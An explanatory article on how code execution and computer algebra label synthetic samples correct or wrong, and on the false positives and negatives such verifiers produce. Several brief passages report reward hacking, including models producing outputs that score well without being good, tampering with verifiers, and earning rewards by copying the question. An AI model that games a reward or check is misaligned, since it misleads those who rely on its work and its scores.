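# Running code and computer algebra to label synthetic samples as right or wrong, and what such checks miss

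## What does it mean to label a sample by running it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to program and do mathematics partly from material that language models have written. This material is easy to produce, but much of it is wrong, and there is too much for people to read, so developers check it automatically. A computer runs each generated program and compares its output with the expected output. For a generated formula, a computer algebra system (software such as SymPy or Mathematica, which manipulates symbols exactly) checks whether the formula equals a stored answer. Each generated item is a *sample*, the verdict "correct" or "wrong" is its *label*, and the procedure that produces the label is a *verifier*. Developers use the labels to select samples for a training set, to reward a model during training, and to compare finished models.

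Suppose the task is to write a function that tells leap years from ordinary ones, and a model writes this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a function meant to identify leap years returns "true" for any year divisible by four. The developer has three tests, each an input with its expected output: 2024 should give true, 2023 false and 2000 true. The computer runs the function on all three years, every output matches, and the sample is labeled "correct". But the function is wrong, because a century year in the Gregorian calendar is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The function returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year. A test on 1900 would have caught the error.

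A different tool, a computer algebra system, checks formulas. Suppose a problem asks how far away a ball lands if it leaves level ground at speed v and angle θ, ignoring air resistance. The reference answer is 2v² sin θ cos θ / g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the sample's answer is v² sin 2θ / g. The two are written differently, but the system subtracts one from the other, applies the identity sin 2θ = 2 sin θ cos θ, and gets zero. It then accepts the sample, correctly in this case.

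### Hard labels

Practitioners call labels of this kind "hard", partly because they allow nothing between yes and no. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal verifier in about twenty lines of Python. The code saves the candidate program and the tests to a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. Running the same program on the same tests again gives the same result, unless it depends on chance or the clock. No person or LLM judge (a language model asked to decide whether a sample is correct) has to form an opinion when the label is assigned.

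In *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on training a model to reason, DeepSeek-AI (2025) decided against using neural reward models (separate networks that score answers) for mathematics and code. The company had observed that these networks are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good.

Repeatability also has a drawback. A tired human marker errs more or less at random, and a second marker may notice, but the leap-year function will pass its three tests every time anyone runs them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about test suites in actual use: a suite that accepts a wrong program once accepts it on every later attempt, so the error never averages out. The labels also still depend on opinion, because somebody, possibly a language model, chose the tests beforehand. *Scoring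 Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) notes that problems with ready-made tests are scarce, and developers have responded by generating tests as well as programs.

### From the task to the verdict

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. They use the term "test oracle" for a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define "ground truth" as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A verifier is a substitute for that oracle. It is the last in a series of steps, and all the earlier ones happen before any sample exists.

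The chain starts with the intended task, which somebody puts into words. A person or a model then writes a reference solution, the program or answer that the verifier will treat as correct. The tests come next, often made by running the reference solution on chosen inputs and recording the outputs. Finally, the sample is run against the tests and labeled right or wrong.

Suppose the person who wanted the leap-year function is a historian dating medieval charters. Medieval Europe used the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year without exception. The historian asks only for "leap years", so a programmer writes a correct Gregorian reference solution and derives a thousand tests from it. A Gregorian sample passes all of them but gives the historian the wrong answer for 1300 and 1400. The two-line function above fails the tests, even though it is what the historian needed.

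Running the sample can't reveal any of this, because a run compares the sample only with the tests. The ball example has the same limitation. If whoever set the problem meant a golf ball in real air, both formulas are wrong even though their difference is zero.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists four places where errors enter during training: the reference answer; the software that extracts a final answer from a long response and prepares it for comparison; the checker or test suite; and any access that lets the model tamper with its verifier. Extraction and formatting errors are easy to overlook. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2".

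### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

The leap-year function returns true for 1900. If the task uses the Gregorian calendar, the function is wrong, however many other tests it passes. One failed test proves a sample wrong, provided that the test is correct (the historian's case shows that this can't be assumed) and that the failure comes from the sample and not from the system that runs it.

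The software that runs and checks samples can itself fail. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically written verifiers, therefore has a separate category beside pass and fail for runs with no valid decision, where the verifier is missing, times out, crashes or emits garbled output. The textbook's twenty lines of code score a time-out as zero. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), which describes the training of a coding model, reports that 6.9% of the instances in one set of training environments were invalid, so even a perfect sample could have scored zero on them. Most were invalid because they failed a check of their own starting state.

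A pass shows only that these tests found no fault. Dijkstra concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to show that bugs are present, "but never to show their absence". His example is a very simple device, a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. It has 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical inputs.

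Testing can prove a function correct if the possible inputs are finite in number and every one is tried, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Someone who needs Gregorian leap years only from 1583 to 2100 can try all 518 of them. Most test suites don't come close to covering every input. MBPP, a popular set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task by Zhang's count, and an extended version has about 105. Even passing all 518 leap-year tests would show only that the function agrees with a list of expected outputs, which came from a reference solution.

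When computer algebra reduces the difference between a sample formula and the reference formula to zero, the two are equal, apart from exceptional points and software faults. The reference itself may still be the wrong formula.

### How many accepted samples are correct?

A verifier can accept a wrong sample, which is a *false positive*, or reject a correct one, which is a *false negative*. The leap-year function that passes its three tests is a false positive if the task is to implement the Gregorian rule. Rejecting "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2" is a false negative. Barr and colleagues, using terms from logic, call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no test oracle is both. Which verdicts count as errors also depends on what the developer wants the label to mean. Gupta and Joshi note that a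 correct final answer reached through flawed reasoning is a false positive if the label is meant to cover the reasoning.

The quality of the accepted pile depends on the generator as well as on the verifier. Write p for the probability that a generated sample is correct, τ for the probability that the verifier accepts a correct sample, and f for the probability that it accepts a wrong one. So f is the false-positive rate, and 1 − τ is the false-negative rate. A sample is correct and accepted with probability τp. It is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Every accepted sample belongs to one of these two groups, which gives the formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses:

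share of accepted samples that are correct = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Take a verifier that accepts 95% of correct samples and 10% of wrong ones, and give it 2,000 samples from each of two generators.

| | Generator right 30% of the time | Generator right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct samples | 600 | 100 |
| Correct and accepted | 570 | 95 |
| Wrong samples | 1,400 | 1,900 |
| Wrong but accepted | 140 | 190 |
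| All accepted | 710 | 285 |
| Share of accepted that are correct | 80% | 33% |

The verifier is the same in both columns, and its overall accuracy barely differs. It labels 91.5% of samples correctly for the stronger generator and just over 90% for the weaker one. But most developers building a training set keep only the accepted samples, and with the weaker generator, two-thirds of those are wrong.

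The odds that an accepted sample is correct equal the generator's own odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by τ/f, which is 9.5 here. If the generator is right less than about 9.5% of the time, most of the samples this verifier accepts are wrong. For 95% of the accepted samples from the weaker generator to be correct, with τ unchanged, the developer would have to reduce f to about 0.26%, which means accepting only one in every 380 wrong samples. Generators are by definition mostly wrong on hard tasks, so the same test suite gives worse labels on those tasks.

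Iyengar shows that if a system submits a random accepted sample, drawing more samples for the task raises its chance of being right towards the share given by the formula, but never past it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the effect of the generator in practice. They took programs that had passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks, ran them on much larger hidden test suites, and found that programs from weaker models failed more often.

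Some writers define the false-positive rate as the share of accepted samples that are wrong, and others as the share of wrong samples that are accepted. Using the second definition, as the formula does, Iyengar finds that the rate *rises* with the generator's ability. A strong model's wrong programs pass the tests more often, even though a smaller share of its accepted programs is wrong. So f depends on the generator as well as the test suite, and measured values vary widely across both.

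### From scoring programs to training on the verdict

Researchers were running the output of language models for years before the term RLVR existed. HumanEval, APPS and MBPP, three collections of programming problems from 2021, came with unit tests, so anyone could score a model's code by executing it. In *PAL* (2022), the model turns a word problem into a short Python program, and a Python interpreter runs it to compute the answer. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) traces the idea of breaking up word problems in this way to work from 2017, and reports that PAL beat much larger models on 13 reasoning tasks. PAL's interpreter does the arithmetic for the model, but it does not check anything. If the model misreads the problem and writes the wrong program, the interpreter will accurately compute the wrong quantity.

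In late 2024, *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how to train an open language model, introduced the term *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, for using such checks to train models as well as score them. Reinforcement learning lets a model produce outputs and then makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward for a language model had usually come from a neural network that imitated human preferences. RLVR replaces that network with a verifier, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer (10 points in *Tulu 3*) and nothing for a wrong one. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction-following, and left code execution to later work.

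*DeepSeek-R1* also checked code by running solutions to competition problems against predefined tests. The verdicts evidently carry a lot of information, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rule-based rewards alone, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. More recent designs extend the reward to whole sessions of work. In *CUA-SWE*'s (2026) scheme for software repair, the scorer starts from a clean copy of the application, transfers the model's edits, rebuilds it and runs the tests. The resulting single score is the reward for every step the model took.

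Most of this training uses an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and *ReAPO* (2026) describes as the most popular approach to RLVR. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a loop in which the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, sixteen in the case of *DeepSeek-R1*, and the verifier scores each one. The algorithm calculates each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that the model's outputs become more like the answers marked correct and less like the rest. The older algorithm in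 *Tulu 3*, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it does not need that network.

If four of sixteen responses pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all sixteen pass, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If exactly one passes, its advantage is about +3.9. A lone accepted response on a hard problem is therefore reinforced more than twice as strongly as each of the four, even if it is a false positive.

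## How does a test suite turn generated code into a label?

The verdict behind these rewards comes from a mechanical routine, which takes about twenty lines of code for a short function like the leap-year one. The routine is more complex when the sample is a patch (a set of edits to an existing software project), because the project may have thousands of files and rely on many outside packages. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that much later work follows. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives the project's code and an issue (a bug report or feature request) and has to write a patch that resolves the issue.

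### From patch to verdict

The first step is to build an isolated environment, usually a container, with the right version of Python and of every package the project uses. The isolation protects the machine from the generated code and keeps other software from affecting the result. Jimenez and colleagues worked out the installation by hand for each release of each project. For *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent install each project and reviewed the agent's work. They required more than 80% of the project's own tests to pass, so a project can enter the collection with some tests already failing.

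Next, the verifier applies the patch with a standard Unix program. A patch that refers to the wrong lines may not apply, and the sample then counts as wrong even if the idea behind it is good. Such failures were common in 2023, when only 43% of the patches from the model Claude 2 applied.

The verifier then runs the tests under a time limit, because no general method can tell whether a running program will ever finish. Ficek and colleagues allow three seconds per test on short exercises, and Yang and colleagues allow two minutes for a test run on a whole project. Any limit can produce a false negative when a correct program is slow.

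Finally, the verifier uses a small program to convert the testing software's log into "pass" or "fail" for each test. A simpler method reads only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. *SWE-Factory* (2025) reports that the exit code accurately reflects whether the tests passed, but is less precise at identifying tasks in which a fix truly repairs a failing test. In one case, the tests failed at first because an error in the project's structure stopped them from running properly. The fix removed that error and all 21 tests passed, so the earlier failure was not evidence that the tests detected the bug.

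A patch is labeled "correct" only if it passes every required test. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that this rule gives the same result for a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and a missing patch.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

Suppose a user reports that the project's faulty leap-year function treats 1900 as a leap year. A test on 1900 fails on the old code and passes after the fix, so it is a *fail-to-pass* test. Tests on 2023 and 2024 pass both before and after, so they are *pass-to-pass* tests. The verifier needs both kinds, because a patch that returns "false" for every year would pass the test on 1900 and fail only the test on 2024. *StatePortal* (2026) stresses that these names describe a test relative to two particular versions of the code. To assign them, someone has to run the test on both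 versions rather than just read it.

Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and 40% have two or more. The other 60% rely on a single test, which may contain several checks, to determine whether the patch resolved the issue. A median of 51 further tests per task check that the rest of the project still works.

The same two runs determine whether a task enters the collection. Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests, which are changes programmers proposed to the projects. They kept the 11,407 that the projects had accepted and that both resolved an issue and edited test files. They then ran the new tests on the old code before and after applying the programmers' own fix, which serves as the reference solution. They kept the 2,294 tasks for which everything installed and ran and at least one test went from failing to passing.

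Later collections tighten the rule. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) adds a run of the original code without the new tests, and discards any task in which the reference fix makes a passing test fail. Even careful human review misses some bad tasks. *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) reran the tests for 500 SWE-bench tasks that human annotators had vetted, and dropped 44 because either no test went from failing to passing or the tests never executed the lines the fix changed.

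### What the admission rule leaves unchecked

The rule checks the tests on only two programs, the faulty code and the reference fix, but every sample the tests later label is a different program.

In the earlier example of the complaint about 1900, tests on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 meet the admission rule. But a patch that adds a special exception for 1900 also passes them, even though it still gets 1800 and 2100 wrong. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a valid fail-to-pass test may cover only one manifestation of an issue and may steer a model towards a partial repair.

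Tests can also be too strict. If a test calls a helper function by the name the original programmer chose, a correct patch that uses a different name fails. Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks of this type, but subtler unstated requirements are harder to find. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used LLM judges to flag tasks whose tests seemed to require something the task description did not. On flagged tasks, 90% of the 2,434 failing patches failed tests for the issue but broke nothing else that the tests covered, compared with 51% of the 812 failing patches on tasks that neither judge flagged. Tests that reject reasonable fixes would produce this pattern, but difficult issues could too.

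A test suite can be too loose and too strict at the same time. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an issue in the web server Caddy, which failed to start if a setting called default_bind listed several addresses. The model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix. But the test did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do check, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so the official labels for these two patches are debatable.

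*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes a pipeline that uses the same admission rule to build training tasks, and states that the rule does not guarantee that the tests match the instruction. The team found tests whose expected output was a typo, and instructions that referred to private Slack discussions.

### What a run catches and what it misses

Running a program exposes syntax errors, which keep it from starting. It also exposes crashes, endless loops and wrong outputs if a test triggers them. None of this requires understanding the program, which is why the method works on millions of samples.

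Errors on untested inputs, like the leap-year function's error on 1900, are common. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, the human-vetted subset, failed new tests. A test suite also misses any requirement that nobody wrote a test for. A leap-year function that secretly saved every query to disk would pass any test of its outputs. Each task in *SWE-Gate* (2026) includes a repair that passes the functional test but violates a separate engineering requirement, so a second test is needed to detect the violation.

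### Inserting bugs to make wrong samples

Developers also want samples known to be wrong, such as broken code for a model to repair. Yang and colleagues produce them by damaging working projects. They insert a candidate bug, run the project's existing tests, and keep the candidate only if at least one test that used to pass now fails. They discard candidates whose tests run for more than two minutes. The original code serves as the reference solution.

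| How the candidate bug arises | Share that broke a test | Number kept |
|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug into a function | 56.0% | 17,887 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 |
| A program makes a mechanical edit, such as swapping + for − | 40.2% | 15,641 |
| A model undoes an earlier pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 |
| A program combines bugs that already broke a test | 96.9% | 10,092 |

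The result was about 50,000 broken versions of 128 projects, at a total cost of $1,360. The label "wrong" is well founded here because the failing test had passed on the original code minutes earlier. The other half of the candidates get no label. When every test still passes, either the edit did no harm or the tests do not cover the damage, and the run can't show which. For instance, a model that rewrites a function from its description may write it correctly.

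This filter keeps only the bugs that the existing tests can catch. Using the surviving samples to measure how many wrong programs the same tests accept would therefore always give zero. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) notes that many inserted bugs fall outside what the tests exercise, so it has a model study the tests first and then break the behaviour they check. Fewer bugs are discarded this way, but those that remain are tied even more closely to the tests. They may also differ from real mistakes. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes an alternative called BugPilot, in which an agent tries to add a feature and the developers keep the bugs it introduces by accident.

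The task description also comes from the tests. Yang and colleagues give a model the inserted bug, one fail-to-pass test and the output of the failed run, and ask it for a realistic bug report. The report therefore agrees with the test, but it may describe only the symptom that this test detects.

### The chance that a bug survives

Suppose a bug makes a program give the wrong output on a fraction p of its possible inputs, and a tester picks inputs at random. One test misses the bug with probability 1 − p. If the picks are independent, n tests all miss it with probability

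(1 − p)ⁿ

For samples with this particular bug, this is the false-positive rate f from the previous section.

| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | 3 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% survive | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 97% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% | 74% |

Three random tests have only about a 3% chance of catching a bug that affects 1% of inputs, and a hundred still miss more than a third of such bugs. As the suite grows, the bugs it misses are increasingly those that affect few inputs. Whether these bugs matter depends on how the code is used, since an attacker may choose a rare input.

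Hand-written tests are not random, so they can be better or worse than random tests at catching a bug. The faulty leap-year function is wrong on three years in every 400, or 0.75% of them, so a hundred random years would miss the bug 47% of the time. A tester who knows the Gregorian rule tries 1900 first and catches it with one test. Programmers deliberately test empty lists, zeros and the largest allowed values, because mistakes cluster there. But a tester who doesn't know the century rule may write a hundred tests on recent years, none of which can reveal the bug. The formula would greatly overstate that suite's chance of finding the bug, because the tests all repeat the same check.

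Random testing also needs an expected output for every input. *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took the outputs from a reference solution and had a model propose the inputs, which raised the average from 1.4 tests per problem to 184. If those inputs were random, 184 tests would miss a bug that affects 1% of possible inputs about 16% of the time. They would never reveal a mistake in the reference solution, because the expected outputs come from it.

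### Tests written by a model

Many tasks have no trusted reference solution, so developers ask a model to write the expected outputs too. *UnitCoder* (Ma, Shao and colleagues, 2025) did this for raw code from a training corpus. One model wrote a test for each function. Functions that passed went into the dataset, and another model rewrote those that failed, for several rounds if necessary. This produced more than 500,000 programs. When a function fails, either the function or the test may be wrong, but this procedure always changes the function. If the test is wrong, the rewriting can turn correct code into faulty code that passes.

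Generated tests are often wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) found that 35–51% of one model's tests were valid on one benchmark, and 54–73% of another model's tests were valid on a second benchmark. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), 72.1% of 14,320 generated tests were usable, and wrong expected outputs made up 15.6% of the failures.

If a sample must pass every test, adding tests lets fewer bugs through but rejects more correct samples, because one invalid test can be enough to reject every correct program. Suppose each test is valid with probability 95%, independently of the others. Ten tests are then all valid 60% of the time, and 25 tests only 28% of the time. Many researchers avoid this problem by ranking samples by how many tests they pass, which tolerates a few invalid tests but no longer gives a yes-or-no label.

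Ficek and colleagues measure ranking in this way. For each problem they collected about five solutions of varying quality, and ranked them with a large existing test suite, averaging 764 tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval. The model under study then wrote its own tests, and the researchers checked how often those tests put the best solution first. With ten tests per problem, the rate ranged from 56% for a small Llama model to 88% for OpenAI's o3-mini. More tests helped some models more than others:

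| Tests per problem | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 83.8% | 86.2% | 88.2% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 77.5% | 79.1% | 81.4% | 80.9% | 81.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.4% | 78.2% | 83.7% | 78.0% | 77.6% |

These figures probably overstate how well the tests work. The researchers chose solutions spread evenly from nearly useless to perfect, and picking the best of those is easier than separating a correct program from one with a single rare bug.

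In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used tests for a harder task, choosing one program from up to 200 attempts at the same problem. Using a hundred tests instead of one raised the share of problems solved by about 11 percentage points for programs written by a weak model, and by 5 points for those written by a stronger one. The gains were largest on hard problems. In one pairing of models, though, results got worse as the number of candidate programs grew. The researchers suggest this is because a larger pool contains more wrong programs that happen to pass the tests.

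Newer models still struggle to write tests for whole projects. Lu and colleagues had current coding agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches that the official tests had already labeled. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more even, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones. The best agent's tests met the admission rule and labeled every patch correctly on just 9.2% of tasks. That standard is severe, since one error among more than a hundred patches is enough to fail a task, and the researchers had deliberately removed easy tasks. The averages are more useful to someone building a dataset. If half the incoming patches were correct, about 81% of the patches accepted by GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be correct, but the tests would also reject about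 half of the correct patches.

Some false rejections should be easy to find. In *VerifierBench*, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every sample for their task. A developer with even one known correct sample can detect such a verifier by running it on that sample.

### When the program and the test share a mistake

A model that has learned the incorrect rule that every fourth year is a leap year will write the faulty function. Its tests may well include 1900 with "true" as the expected output. The function passes, and so does any other program with the same mistake. The escape formula does not apply because the test uses the input that would expose the bug but expects the wrong output. Even a thousand more tests from the same model may all repeat the error.

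Running programs and tests against each other does not solve this, because it rewards agreement and so amplifies a mistake that the majority shares. When no reference solution exists, Wang and colleagues score each program by the share of tests it passes, giving more weight to tests with high scores, and score each test in the same way by the programs that pass it. They repeat the calculation until the scores settle, and use them only to rank candidates. Suppose two of three programs wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year and two of three tests expect that answer. The wrong programs each start with a score of 0.67 and the right one with 0.33. After one more round the scores are 0.89 and 0.11, and they continue towards 1 and 0.

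The risk grows when the model can read the program it is testing. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, studied 318 Java methods with real bugs, each in a faulty and a repaired version. One faulty method wrongly returned "false" when comparing two pieces of text that had the same letters but were stored as different types. A model that read this code wrote a test that expected "false".

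Across 13 model configurations, 3.84% of the tests written from faulty code asserted the bug, meaning that they passed on the faulty version and failed on the repaired one, compared with 0.46% of the tests written from repaired code. The share of tests that exposed the bug was 2.98% with faulty code and 8.51% with repaired code. These percentages are small because most tests pass on both versions. The effect is larger when counted by method. Given faulty code, the average model wrote at least one test asserting the bug for 62 of the 318 methods, and at least one test exposing it for only 45. Models whose tests exposed the most bugs when given repaired code also tended to write tests that asserted the most bugs when given faulty code.

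Ficek and colleagues found the same weakness in Python exercises. Every model they tried wrote worse tests when it was shown a possibly incorrect solution, even when the prompt warned against trusting the solution. Hiding the solution removes this influence, but a wrong solution can still pass if its author and the test's author misread the task in the same way.

Developers commonly clean up generated tests by discarding every test that the current code fails, on the assumption that the test is wrong. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) reports that this can remove tests that would have exposed a bug.

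## How does a computer algebra system decide that two formulas agree?

Unlike a test suite, a computer algebra system can compare two formulas for every value of their variables at once. This always works for polynomials and some related formulas. No general method exists for broader classes of formulas, so checkers fall back on rules of thumb and tests at random values. A checker also has to find the answer in a page of text and read its notation first, and most of the errors that researchers have measured occur in these two steps.

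### From a written answer to a verdict

A model solving the earlier problem about the ball might end with "so the ball lands at R = v² sin 2θ / g", while the reference answer is 2v² sin θ cos θ / g. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, describes a checker for answers like this one.

The checker first extracts the answer with a regular expression, a search pattern for text. Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, so the checker then normalises the formula by removing commands that affect only the layout. It also removes the "R =". Next it parses the formula, turning the LaTeX into a SymPy expression that records which operation applies to what. For instance, the parser must read sin 2θ as the sine of 2θ, not as sin 2 multiplied by θ. SymPy's parser failed on about 9% of the answers, so a language model translated those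 into SymPy code. The language model was given only the extracted formula and did not judge whether it was correct.

As its last step, the checker compares the answer with the reference, both symbolically and numerically. SymPy tries to simplify the difference between the two formulas to zero. If the problem asks for an indefinite integral, the difference can be any constant, because adding a constant gives another correct answer. For the numerical comparison, the checker gives every variable a random value, evaluates both formulas, and counts them as a match if they differ by less than 0.002%. It repeats this five times with new values. The numerical comparison can keep a correct answer from being rejected when it looks nothing like the reference. For one problem with the reference ½√x, Mathematica returns e^(½(log x − 2 log 2)), which is the same function.

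Neither comparison works if the variable names differ. If a sample uses v₀ for the launch speed and the reference uses v, the sample will fail both, because the software treats v₀ and v as unrelated quantities.

Many developers use Math-Verify, an open-source checker from the AI company Hugging Face. Its documentation, which Ecosyste.ms' *Math-Verify* reproduces, describes the same sequence with more special rules. The software tries its search patterns from the most specific answer format to the most general, and prefers matches near the end of the response. It converts "10%" to 0.1, "x = 1" to 1 and "10 cm" to 10. These conversions prevent many false negatives but discard information, so a checker that drops units treats 10 cm and 10 m as the same answer.

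Math-Verify's verdict can depend on which of two expressions is the reference. It accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. The developers chose this rule because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by copying the question.

### Polynomials and their normal form

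A polynomial has a *normal form*, a standard way of writing it that doesn't depend on how it was originally written. The software finds this form by multiplying out the brackets, collecting like terms and putting them in a fixed order. For example, (x + 1)(x − 1) + 1 becomes x². Two polynomials are equal for every x exactly when their normal forms match, so comparing the forms gives a certain answer either way. If the forms differ, the polynomials differ for almost every x, because subtracting one from the other leaves a nonzero polynomial, and a nonzero polynomial whose highest power is d has at most d roots.

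The method also works for fractions of polynomials, after cross-multiplying, and for polynomials in sin θ and cos θ, if the software also replaces every cos² θ with 1 − sin² θ. It covers the two formulas for the ball once the software expands sin 2θ, so a checker can always determine whether they agree. The remaining obstacle is the size of the expanded formulas. For example, a product of 30 brackets, each the sum of two variables that appear in no other bracket, expands to 2³⁰ terms, more than a billion.

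### Why no method works for every formula

In 1968, Daniel Richardson proved that no procedure can decide, for every formula in a certain class, whether the formula equals zero. Weisstein, in *Richardson's Theorem*, defines the class as the formulas built from the rational numbers, π, ln 2 and the variable x using addition, multiplication, composition (putting one function inside another), and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. Many formulas in an ordinary physics course belong to this class.

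The proof turns a question about whole numbers into a question about formulas. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation p = 0, in several variables, has a solution in integers. The sine function gives a way to pick out integers, because sin² πx is zero exactly when x is one. The version of the proof in *Undecidable problems* (2012), a survey, builds the function

4p² − 2 + G · (sin² πx₁ + … + sin² πxₙ)

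where G is a polynomial that keeps the total positive unless the equation has an integer solution. At an integer solution, p and all the sines are zero, so the total is −2. A procedure that could tell whether such a function ever drops below zero would therefore solve the integer problem, which is impossible. A further substitution packs the several variables into one. The absolute value then links the sign of a function to equality, because |f| − f is zero everywhere exactly when f is never negative.

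The theorem rules out a single procedure for the whole class, but any particular pair of formulas may still be easy. Computer algebra systems therefore apply a large collection of rewriting rules to the difference between the two formulas and stop when none of them helps. If the difference doesn't simplify to zero, the formulas may be different, or the software may lack the right rule. To prove that they differ, the checker needs a point where both formulas are defined and their values are clearly unequal.

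ASyMOB shows how easily a system's simplification rules can fail to establish that two formulas agree. Shalyt and colleagues generated its 35,368 problems from 100 originals on integrals, limits, series, differential equations and hypergeometric functions. In some variants they inserted expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax) or the harder sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1))) / (Ax). These leave the correct answer unchanged, so the reference needs no new calculation. SymPy did not recognise two of the five harder types as equal to 1, so a correct sample that left one of those two in its answer could fail the symbolic comparison.

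The researchers also had SymPy solve the problems itself. As expected, it solved all 100 originals, since they had used computer algebra to validate them, but it solved only 21.9% of the variants with a disguised 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025, solved 84.7% of those variants without running code. The language models in the study averaged 74.6% on the originals and 46.8% on the whole benchmark.

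Some software can return "undecided". Wolfram Research's *PossibleZeroQ* (2007), a page of documentation for the language behind Mathematica, gives the example

erf(log 4 + 2 log sin(π/8)) − erf(log(2 − √2))

where erf is a function common in statistics. The difference is exactly zero, because 4 sin²(π/8) equals 2 − √2. The ordinary equality test returns the question unchanged, a numerical test reports a zero, and the most thorough simplifier proves it. A checker with only two labels has to convert "undecided" into one of them, and if it chooses "wrong", it discards correct samples.

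This example contains no variables, and the theoretical results are stronger for constants than for functions. According to *What is a closed-form number?*, Richardson described a procedure that correctly tells whether a constant built from exponentials, logarithms and roots is zero, if it finishes. It always finishes if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about exponentials, is true. But *Calcium* (2020), which presents software for exact arithmetic, reports that apparently nobody had fully implemented the procedure. Different numbers can also be very hard to tell apart. *Calcium* mentions exp(−e^(−e^N)), which is never exactly 1 but agrees with 1 to more than 9,500 decimal places when N = 10.

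### Testing at random points

Random tests are better at catching wrong polynomials than wrong programs, because a bug may affect few of a program's inputs, while a wrong polynomial is wrong almost everywhere. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma makes this precise. Take the difference between the sample and the reference, and let d be its total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any one term. If the difference is not the zero polynomial, and the tester picks each variable's value independently and at random from a set of S numbers, then

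probability that the difference comes out as zero ≤ d / S

For a polynomial of degree 10 and a million possible values, the chance that a wrong formula passes is at most 10 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. Two independent tests reduce this bound to 1 in 10 billion. With a single variable, the polynomial has at most ten roots, so at most ten of the million values can let a wrong formula pass. The lemma gives the same bound for any number of variables.

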